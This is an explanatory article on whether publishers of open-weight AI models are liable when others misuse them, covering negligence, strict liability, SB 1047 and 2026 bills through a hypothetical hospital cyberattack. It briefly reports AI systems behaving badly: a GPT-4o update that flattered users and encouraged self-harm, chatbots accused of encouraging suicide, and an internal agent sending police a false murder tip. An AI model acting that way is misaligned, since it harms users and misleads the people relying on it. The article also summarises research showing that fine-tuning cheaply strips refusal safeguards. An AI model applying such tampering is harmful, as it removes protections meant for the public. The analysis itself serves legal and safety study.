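# Liability of open-weight AI developers for misuse by others

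## What publishing model weights changes, and who could be liable

Some companies that train AI models publish them for anyone to download. A few of the people who download them will use them to do harm, and the company will usually not know who they are. Lawyers, legislators and AI researchers disagree about whether the company should be liable for that harm. Some would rely on negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Others would hold the company liable even if it took every care. Many advocates of open software want an exemption, or a safe harbor that protects developers who meet stated conditions. Much of the disagreement arises because a developer that publishes a model gives up most of its control over what others do with it.

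### Weights, fine-tuning and the word "open"

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does its tasks well. This is expensive, but running the finished model costs far less. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology reports to make it better at summarizing them. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

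An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. "Open-source" is a stricter term, which Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves for models released with their training data and code, so that others can study or rebuild them. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI, which few models meet. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the account of training data that the definition requires. Laws use the term in several senses, so a model can be open-source under one statute but not under another.

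Publishers can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such terms are effective, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it.

### What a publisher gives up and what it keeps

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, and customers send requests over the internet to servers that the developer controls. A developer that hosts its model this way has five powers that bear on liability, and publishing the weights affects all of them.

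| Power | Hosted model | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Watching use | The developer can scan requests for signs of misuse | Nobody outside sees what happens on a private machine |
| Refusing a user | The developer can check identities and close accounts | Anyone with a copy can run it |
| Patching | One update reaches every user | Old copies stay as they were unless their owners replace them |
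| Withdrawing | The developer can switch the model off | Copies stay in circulation |
| Tracing harm | Logs can tie an output to an account | No central logs exist; tests may show which model a copy descends from |

Once others have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not roll back in the same way. At the time of the comparison, the model was being downloaded more than three million times a month from the website Hugging Face. Publishers can ship filters with the weights to screen requests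 and answers, but users can switch them off.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, takes the same view. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI says that the options to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw a model are "lost permanently" on release. It also lists the benefits to users, who can run the model privately, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it because no provider can change it or take it away. Honest users want these benefits, which come in large part from the publisher's loss of control.

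Some control remains after a model's weights are published. The publisher can stop offering downloads, which makes the model harder to find. Many people use open-weight models through a company's servers, and that company can monitor its customers and refuse to serve them. A criminal who wants privacy will avoid both the publisher's downloads and hosted services. Researchers can sometimes work out from a model's weights which models it was derived from, and a publisher can build an identifying mark into the weights. These methods identify the model but not the person who ran it.

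The publisher still controls every decision made before release, including the choice of training data. It can also test the model by trying to strip the safeguards itself, as an attacker would. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. The scarcity of reported tests is relevant to any argument about what a reasonable developer does.

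The developer also decides whether and when to publish the weights. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers from 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Hosting a model first gives a developer time to see how people misuse it and to change its plans before releasing the weights, though the developer may not use the time that way.

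### How well safeguards survive

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, holds up poorly against tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. It counted only attacks after which the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74, though some already had weak refusals, including one that scored 0.64 before tampering.

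Five of the 21 models were versions that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Most of these resisted it no better than the ordinary versions. Only one had an appreciably lower worst-case score, but it lost general ability, scoring 0.18 on the general test against about 0.45 for the ordinary version. The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. In early tests, Hossain and colleagues found two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, about as easy to tamper with.

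A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to hazardous biology and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

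This is probably the best evidence that a publisher can add a lasting safeguard before release. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, and the experiment covered only biology. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defense require many of the same skills, and they cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They add that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

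So a company that publishes a model with strong hacking skills can hardly say that it did not expect people to remove the safeguards. But an injured person would struggle to name a safeguard that would have worked, other than not publishing the model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A publisher would naturally reply that the criminals could have used another model. The strength of this argument depends on what else was available at the time.

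*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The closed-model labs may have had private models at those levels earlier.

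The lag seems somewhat longer for cyberattacks. In July 2026 AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real network with a security team should be harder to attack. The models' own safeguards barely hindered the testers.

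In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged the leading closed models by six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the group's cybersecurity index, against 171 for the closed leaders, though Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened over the summer. A model that trails the leaders can still do harm. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, includes a report from late October that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

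The US government last studied the question at length in 2024. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Epoch AI estimated that year that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The agency's advice has little bearing on models that trail by three to seven months.

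For liability, how an open model compares with closed models may matter less than how it compares with other open models. Another open model of equal skill gives a criminal a good substitute, while a closed one is a poor substitute because its developer can monitor the account and shut it down. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, when a model with a higher score on Raschka's index had been free to download for almost four weeks. By that measure, Amazon added little to what a criminal could already get. The first developer to publish a model at a new level of skill adds much more, so it has a weaker argument that criminals could have used another model.

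### Who could owe what to whom

Harm from an open-weight model can involve up to six parties. The publisher trains the model and releases the weights. A host, such as Hugging Face, stores copies and distributes them. A modifier changes the model, a deployer runs it as part of a product or service, and a user tells it what to do. The victim suffers the harm. One person may fill several of these roles.

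The user, the modifier, the host and the publisher are all possible defendants, but some are harder to reach than others. The user who committed the crime is the most obviously to blame, but is often the hardest to find or to collect from. Modifiers may be anonymous, and there are many of them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also note that hosts struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. The publisher can be identified and often has money, but it may still be out of reach. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, so an American victim may have to sue a foreign company and then collect.

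People use "liability" loosely for three legal consequences: damages, penalties and orders. Damages are money that a defendant owes to a victim, normally after a lawsuit in which the victim proves harm and a legal link between the harm and the defendant's conduct. Penalties are money that a company owes to the state for breaking a rule, and a legislature can impose them even where nobody has been injured. An order can forbid a release or stop one in progress. It still works after the launch of a hosted model, because the developer can switch the model off. If the weights have been published, a court can tell the company to stop distributing them, but it cannot bring back the copies. An order is therefore most useful before publication, when the harm is still only predicted and the case for the order is hardest to prove.

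### The test case

A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. A company trains a model for $200 million, using 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and publishes the weights free of charge. A stranger spends $5,000 on fine-tuning that removes the safeguards. A criminal group then uses the modified model to attack a hospital network, causing $600 million in damage and injuring a patient.

The company is the publisher and the stranger is the modifier. The criminal group is the user and runs the model itself, so there is no separate deployer who might have noticed the attack. The hospital network and the patient are both victims, but the difference in their losses matters because courts have generally been more willing to award damages for bodily injury than for purely financial harm.

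The sums matter too. The company made nearly all of the investment behind the tool, since the stranger spent one forty-thousandth as much. The damage is three times the cost of training, and the company charged nothing for the download. The training figures exceed the thresholds in SB 1047, the California bill on large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024.

A court would want to know several facts that remain open: whether the company tested how easily its safeguards could be removed, whether a comparable model was already available to download, and whether the group had the skill to carry out the attack without any model or depended on this one at every step.

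## Negligence, strict liability and product liability for a stranger's misuse

The hospital network and the injured patient would probably begin with negligence. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), it is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The victims would have to prove that the publisher owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. The publisher would argue that someone else's crime came between its conduct and their loss. Tort law is mostly state law, so the result could vary by state.

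There is little precedent. Ramakrishnan lists suits against Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI, many of which allege that a chatbot encouraged a suicide or a killing. But these suits concern chatbots the companies hosted themselves. No stranger had altered the model, and the company could monitor it.

### Duty

Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of US case law that courts often follow, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. This duty can extend to guarding against crimes by other people. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court recognized that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against a thief using it to kill. Ramakrishnan finds that courts often keep the duty in place in such cases, at least where the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe.

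The publisher's best reply is that courts are far more protective of ordinary commerce. Car dealers need not check that their customers have driving licences, and judges hesitate to let juries decide whether a gun shop should have screened a buyer better. Most people who download a general-purpose model have lawful uses for it, so it seems more like a car than like anthrax. But selling a car does not usually give a stranger the means to do $600 million of damage, and the comparison weakens as models get better at hacking.

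Some people in the industry want model developers to have no duty at all. Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that liability should attach only to specific applications of a technology, never to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls this view indefensible but leaves open how far a developer's duty should extend to misuse.

### Reasonable care

The victims would argue that the publisher could have paid someone to try removing the safeguards, which cost the stranger only $5,000. They would also argue that it could have given the model to hospitals and other operators of critical systems first, so that they had time to fix their weaknesses. If neither step would have made the release safe, the victims can argue that the publisher should not have released the weights at all. Courts sometimes accept that kind of argument. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held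 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

The publisher's strongest argument is that a general-purpose model is hardly too harmful for anyone to use. Courts weigh the risk of an activity against its benefits in negligence cases, including benefits to other people. Researchers can study open weights, and security teams can use them to find flaws before criminals do. The publisher might also argue that few of its competitors report testing whether their safeguards can survive tampering. That is evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but it is not conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless.

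### Cause

The victims must then show that the publisher's carelessness made a difference. They will first have difficulty identifying the model the group used. Without a host's logs, the evidence would probably have to come from seized computers. The publisher will also argue that the group could have used another open model, or that its members were skilled enough to do without one.

What the victims have to prove depends on the carelessness they allege. If they say the publisher should not have released the weights, they have to show that this group depended on the weights. If they say it should have run a test that it skipped, they also have to show that the test would have made a difference, for instance by leading the publisher to delay the release. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, considers this a serious obstacle to negligence claims against AI developers.

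Ramakrishnan thinks Weil overstates the problem, because judges often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. That inference would help the hospital if it knew which model the criminals used. It would help much less if an equally good model was already free to download, since it is then doubtful that the release made an attack more likely.

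### The criminals' intervening act

Both the stranger and the criminal group acted between the release and the harm. An intervening crime often breaks the chain of legal causation, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A parking attendant who leaves a customer's keys in an unlocked car cannot escape liability to the customer by blaming the thief, because theft was the reason to look after the keys.

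By the same logic, a publisher that should have guarded against hackers cannot use them as an excuse. The removal of the safeguards was also foreseeable, because it can be done cheaply. The publisher can argue that knowing somebody will misuse a model in some way is different from foreseeing this particular attack, and Ramakrishnan accepts that a general-purpose model can be misused in a vast number of ways. That argument would be good if the criminals had found a use that nobody had considered, but it is poor if the publisher's own tests showed that the model could break into corporate networks. A court that has already recognized a duty to guard against hackers is unlikely to hold that their actions break the chain of causation, so the main dispute will probably be over whether that duty exists.

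### Losses and licences

Negligence law clearly covers the patient's injury. The hospital network's claim is less certain, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. The network would have to separate the cost of ruined equipment from lost income. States also differ on whether a careless defendant pays the whole loss or only a share when the criminals cannot pay.

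The publisher's licence will not protect it from either victim's claim. Open releases often come "as is", with a disclaimer of liability for damages, but the disclaimer binds only those who accept the licence, and a hospital patient has not accepted it. The disclaimer might defeat a claim by a company that downloaded the model and lost money using it. A licence can also require users to reimburse the publisher for other people's claims, but the publisher could collect only if it found the criminals.

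### Giving the model away

*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that publishers who give away code or models still have to take due care, even when the gift is very useful to the public. In Choi's view, people have tacitly assumed that the open-source label brings immunity, an idea that draws on the old doctrine of charitable immunity. That doctrine shielded charities from negligence suits, and most US states abandoned it or cut it back during the twentieth century.

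This argument is convincing against anyone who claims blanket immunity for open-source releases, but many defenders of open models don't need that claim. Ng's distinction between a technology and its applications would equally protect a model sold for profit. A publisher could also fully accept the duty of care and still argue that its release was reasonable because of the benefits to others.

The comparison with charity also fits companies poorly, because a company may give away weights to increase demand for something else it sells. That mostly supports Choi's argument, but the argument is weaker on insurance. Courts that abolished charitable immunity could point out that a hospital or church was able to buy liability insurance. A publisher may not find an insurer willing to cover whatever strangers do with its model.

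### The case against strict liability

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that it charges the developer for all the harm its model does, while other people keep most of the benefits. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to its users and $50 million to the developer, and the expected harm is $100 million. Society would gain much more than it lost, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $50 million. Under negligence, the developer could release the model without being liable for that harm, provided it took reasonable care. The objection is strongest for open releases, because a developer that gives its weights away captures an unusually small share of the benefit.

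One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to steal from a crypto wallet. Few people would hold the developer liable just because the model taught well. There is some evidence from other industries for the fear that liability would deter developers from releasing useful models, since liability probably drove some useful vaccines off the market.

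Weil proposes imposing strict liability anyway and rewarding the benefits separately with grants, tax credits or prizes. This works well in theory, but a general grant would not stop a developer from removing a useful ability that might lead to lawsuits, and a government agency seems unlikely to price each ability correctly.

A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, much as the law already does for blasting. Courts would struggle to adopt this rule without legislation, because they have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them, and the current Restatement excludes activities in common use. A legislature could ignore both limits, but it would still have to define which abilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid without human help would presumably qualify.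 The ability to find flaws in complicated software is harder to classify, because defenders need it too.

### Weil's case for it

Weil argues that negligence law covers a developer's precautions but not the decision to carry on a dangerous activity at all. Weil writes that negligence "has no purchase" where science offers no precaution that would have worked. Weil was writing about models whose dangerous behavior nobody can predict or prevent, but the argument fits open weights well. There is no proven way to stop a determined modifier from restoring a model's hacking skills, so the developer's real choice is whether to publish the weights.

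Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the decision to release a product as careless, as the court did in *Lance v. Wyeth*, and doubts that many judges would dismiss a case in which a model urged a child to commit suicide. That is probably right when the model itself misbehaves. But Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may often need to dismiss misuse claims early to protect useful releases. The hospital could therefore lose before any jury considered whether publishing the model was reasonable, which is close to the outcome Weil fears.

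### Harm that the publisher cannot pay for

Every liability rule deters less when the damage exceeds what the defendant owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing among three safety programs for a model that might cause $200 billion in harm. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures. The developer's expected cost is the price of the program plus the probability of the harm times $5 billion. The expected cost to everyone is the same sum with $200 billion in place of $5 billion.

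| Safety program | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer picks the basic program, although the comprehensive one is much better for everyone. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a developer that takes more care may escape liability altogether. With these numbers, the improvement is limited. If courts require the advanced program, the developer will buy it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If they require the comprehensive program, the developer will do better buying the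 basic one and risking bankruptcy.

Weil would use punitive damages to close this gap. After a smaller accident, while the developer can still pay, a court could award extra damages for the larger disaster that the same conduct risked. This works only if a smaller accident happens first. With open weights, the award would also come too late to withdraw the model, because others already have copies, though it could change the developer's mind about the next release.

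The publisher in the test case spent $200 million on training and may not have $600 million to pay the hospital network. Insurance may not cover the shortfall, because an insurer would find it hard to price such a wide range of possible misuse. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five suits over harm to teenagers. Kahn (2026) noted in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the company had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October. Whatever the reason for the filing, anyone with a new claim against the company now has to compete with its other creditors.

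### Reasons not to test

Liability can also give publishers a reason not to learn how dangerous their models are. If a publisher tries to strip its own model's safeguards and finds that it takes an afternoon, the hospital's best evidence would be that test, because it shows the publisher knew of the danger. That knowledge could expose the publisher to punitive damages. The test might also count as proof of diligence, but Ramakrishnan worries that a self-interested company will often decide not to run it. Regulators can make carmakers and chemical companies test their products or report hazards, but AI developers face nothing comparable.

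Victims can trace an attack to a hosted model more easily than to an open-weight one, so a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to release open weights, the riskier option. Under negligence, a court can at least count that choice against the developer. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

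### Product liability

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. It covers only products that someone sells or distributes commercially, so it is hard to apply to free releases. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release may qualify if it promotes the company's other business, but almost certainly does not if it has no commercial motive. The hospital would therefore have to find out why the publisher gave the model away. Courts could drop the commercial requirement, but then a hobbyist who put the model into a free app might also be liable, because product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution.

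Courts have also not settled whether software is a product, although a federal trial court in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as one in 2025. Even if a model is a product, the hospital would need to identify a defect. A model that breaks into a network on command is doing what its user wanted, so the defect would have to be the weakness of its safeguards. The jury would then consider whether a safer design was feasible. Filtering the training data might be a feasible way to prevent biological misuse, but nobody has yet shown that it works for hacking.

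A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" altered the AI model. The stranger's removal of safeguards may be a substantial change, but it is foreseeable, so the publisher in the test case would still be the manufacturer.

### Misuse and the 2026 proposals

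In the fall of 2026 the Trump administration embraced liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better. Under existing law, the hospital has an uncertain negligence claim. The Fulcrum summarizes another set of federal policy recommendations, which would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. A government could follow both by making developers liable when their own systems go wrong and holding only the criminals responsible when they use those systems to commit crimes.

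Much of the new interest in liability comes from harmful behavior that no user asked for. In October, for example, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had sent the police a false tip about a murder, as Kahn reported. Victims of misuse have a harder case because a person chose the harm and the model followed instructions. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness from a glaring malfunction, but a model that follows a criminal's instructions after someone has removed its safeguards has not obviously malfunctioned.

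Most of the proposals in Congress were drafted with agents in mind. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft released on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan says the bill targets harms caused by developers' agents. That description doesn't easily fit weights that criminals altered and ran themselves, so the hospital would have to argue that the group's copy was still the publisher's agent.

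A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy looks more promising for the hospital. It would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Whether it covered the test case would depend on whether the publisher still counted as the developer after a stranger had changed the model.

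The clearest proposal on misuse comes from outside Congress, in a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make publishers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or derivative of their weights, for five years after release. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it covers the test model. The harm may not qualify, though, because the bill requires $1 billion in property damage, 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospital network would have to rely on the disruption of critical infrastructure, or on further attacks with the same model, since the bill adds up harm over any twelve months.

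Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. This bill could have that effect because a publisher would carry five years of risk from copies it cannot monitor or recall. The thresholds would spare small developers, but a frontier company might well keep its weights private. The effect would be greatest on American companies, because US courts can reach their assets. If those companies stopped publishing, criminals could still download capable Chinese models.

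## Responsibility for modified copies in SB 1047 and later US bills

California nearly settled by statute much of what negligence law leaves to judges and juries. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its final text directly addressed a publisher's duties when someone else modifies its model, which most later laws do not.

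### Which models and which modifiers

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the cost threshold would only have risen with inflation. The company that trained the model was its "developer" and was subject to the bill's duties.

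Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would also have counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the price per operation that the publisher in the test case paid, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million. The stranger spent $5,000, so would have had no obligations under the bill.

The publisher's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, copies modified without fine-tuning, and some fine-tuned copies.

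### What the publisher had to do

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Under the bill, a developer had to assess before release whether its model could cause or "materially enable" such harm, and take reasonable care to prevent it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The phrase "materially enable" extended these duties to misuse by others, but the bill did not define it.

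SB 1047 would have required developers to assess the risks of later modification as well as those of the model as shipped. The bill defined modification to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Developers would also have had to keep detailed test records and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would thus have required testing for modification risks, which fear of negligence suits may discourage.

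Three kinds of harm did not count as critical:

- harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere
- harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute
- harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable

The first exclusion was limited because "elsewhere" meant only sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. If a publisher's model output a recipe for a weapon, the publisher could have defended itself by showing that the same recipe was available from a textbook or from a model trained cheaply enough to fall outside the bill, but not by showing that it was available from a rival covered model.

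Some duties in SB 1047 covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled. For example, the developer would have had to be able to shut down those copies, but not to recall copies outside its control, which would have been impossible. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible, to ensure that a derivative's actions could be traced to that derivative. An identifying mark in the weights might have helped to meet that duty.

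### A gap in the definition of a derivative

The clause on fine-tuned copies covers those fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this oddly leaves out any fine-tune that cost $10 million or less, including the stranger's. At the test case's prices, only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and $30 million would produce a derivative. If computing became two-thirds cheaper, no fine-tuned copy would fit the clause.

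This looks like a drafting mistake. The $10 million figure makes sense as the minimum a modifier must spend on fine-tuning to count as a developer, but someone seems to have carried it over into a clause where it has the opposite of the expected effect. When Wiener's office announced the threshold in August 2024, it said that people who spent less on fine-tuning would have no obligations. News reports took this to mean that the original developer remained responsible for cheaper versions. Critics assumed the same and based their main complaint on it.

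The duty on the original model probably closes most of the gap. The publisher in the test case released a covered model, and the stranger downloaded an exact copy, which counted as a derivative regardless of cost. If that copy gave the stranger nearly everything the attack needed, the original model materially enabled the harm, regardless of the later version's legal status. The duty to test for modification supports this reading, since it would achieve little if publishers could ignore the cheapest and most common modifications. The Attorney General could also argue that the criminals' version was a copy "combined with other software", as hacking agents usually are, but that argument would make the $10 million limit on fine-tuned copies nearly meaningless.

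The publisher would argue that the legislature listed which fine-tuned copies counted and left this copy out. A court might accept that argument for duties that mention only derivatives, such as traceability, but would be less likely to accept it as a defense for releasing the original weights.

The argument that the original model materially enabled the harm may apply even when a modifier spends $50 million and becomes a developer itself. The thresholds suggest that responsibility was meant to pass to that modifier, but no clause released the original model's publisher.

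### The hospital attack under SB 1047

The test model exceeds both thresholds, and the $600 million in damage exceeds the harm threshold even after adjusting that threshold for a few years of inflation. The hospital network must also count as critical infrastructure, meaning its loss would have a debilitating effect on, for example, public health or safety in the state. A large network probably qualifies. The remaining question is whether the publisher took reasonable care.

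The bill listed four relevant considerations, including whether the publisher's safety protocol was worse than those of developers with comparable models, so a publisher could have pointed out that its competitors did no better. But if it had never tried to strip its own safeguards, it would have struggled to show that it had assessed the risks of modification as the bill required. If it had tried and found that $5,000 was enough to produce a capable hacking tool, it would have needed a good reason to think the remaining risk was acceptable. The availability of another open model would also have mattered to that judgment.

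Only the Attorney General could have sued under the bill. For a violation that caused injury or property damage, the maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a later violation. If computing made up the whole $200 million, the caps would be $20 million and $60 million. A second attack with the same weights might not trigger the higher cap, because the violation is the developer's conduct, and the developer may have released the weights only once.

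The $20 million penalty is about 3 percent of the hospital network's loss. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which were the larger threat to the publisher. The bill did not specify how that money would reach the victims, but it preserved their rights under other laws. The hospital network and the patient could therefore still have sued for negligence, perhaps using the publisher's safety protocol and audit reports as evidence.

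SB 1047 would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability for a violation to others in exchange for access to the developer's products. A publisher could not have used its licence to make downloaders pay for the publisher's own violation. The strict liability bill from the Future of Life Institute has a similar ban, but would also let victims sue directly, including in class actions.

### Amendments for open-source developers

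The first version of SB 1047, from February 2024, was much harsher on publishers. It treated modified copies as derivatives however much someone had changed them, and developers feared having to be able to shut down copies they no longer held. In June, Wiener limited the shutdown duty to models in the developer's control and added the $100 million threshold. Another June amendment ended the original developer's responsibility for a modified model once the modifier had added at least a quarter of the computing used to train the original. (EU guidance later adopted a similar test with a different fraction.) Wiener then replaced the fraction with a fixed figure, 3 × 10^25 operations.

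The August amendments added the $10 million floor. They also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care, and dropped the threat of perjury charges over safety certifications. The final bill gave the open-source community one of nine seats on a new Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve changes to the computing thresholds.

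These changes helped modifiers and small companies substantially, but they were less help to a company that wanted to publish a very large model, because it was still responsible for what others might do with the weights.

### The objections and how far the final text met them

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in August 2024 that the bill would hold the original developer liable for other people's misuse and that its "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models. The second point was out of date. The June amendments had already limited the shutdown duty, so a publisher would not have to delete a model that a programmer had downloaded.

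Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, campaigned against SB 1047 on behalf of startups. The bill's dollar thresholds largely protected startups from direct duties, and increasingly so as computing became cheaper, because the bill did not cover models that cost less than $100 million to train. But a startup that built its product on a big company's open weights could still be harmed if that company stopped publishing weights, which no threshold for modifiers could prevent.

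Andrew Ng thought SB 1047 was wrong in principle. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and said no motor maker could guarantee that its motors would never be used in a bomb. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that making developers liable for bad uses of their technology would stop its development. The final text partly met these objections by requiring reasonable care rather than a guarantee and by excluding harms to which the model made no material contribution. But it still regulated the model itself, which Ng opposed.

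The motor comparison is less convincing for the hospital attack. A capable model can do much of a hacker's work, whereas a motor is one part of a bomb and does not choose the target or find a way past the guards. Ng's objection is much stronger when a model only explains something or writes ordinary code that a criminal then uses.

Meta told Wiener that the bill would deter companies from releasing open models, because they would face liability for uses they could not control. The amendments addressed this objection less than any other. If no safeguard survives determined fine-tuning, taking reasonable care with a dangerous model may mean keeping the weights private. The bill could therefore have prevented some open releases, an outcome its supporters could accept for a model that can wreck a hospital network.

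Wiener usually replied that the bill would require the largest companies to do the safety testing they had already promised. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode, a youth organization, sponsored the bill and defended it on similar grounds. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning, joined two other professors in calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Their case for testing is good, but a promise to test is a smaller commitment than exposure to damages, and a company could sincerely have promised to test while objecting to liability.

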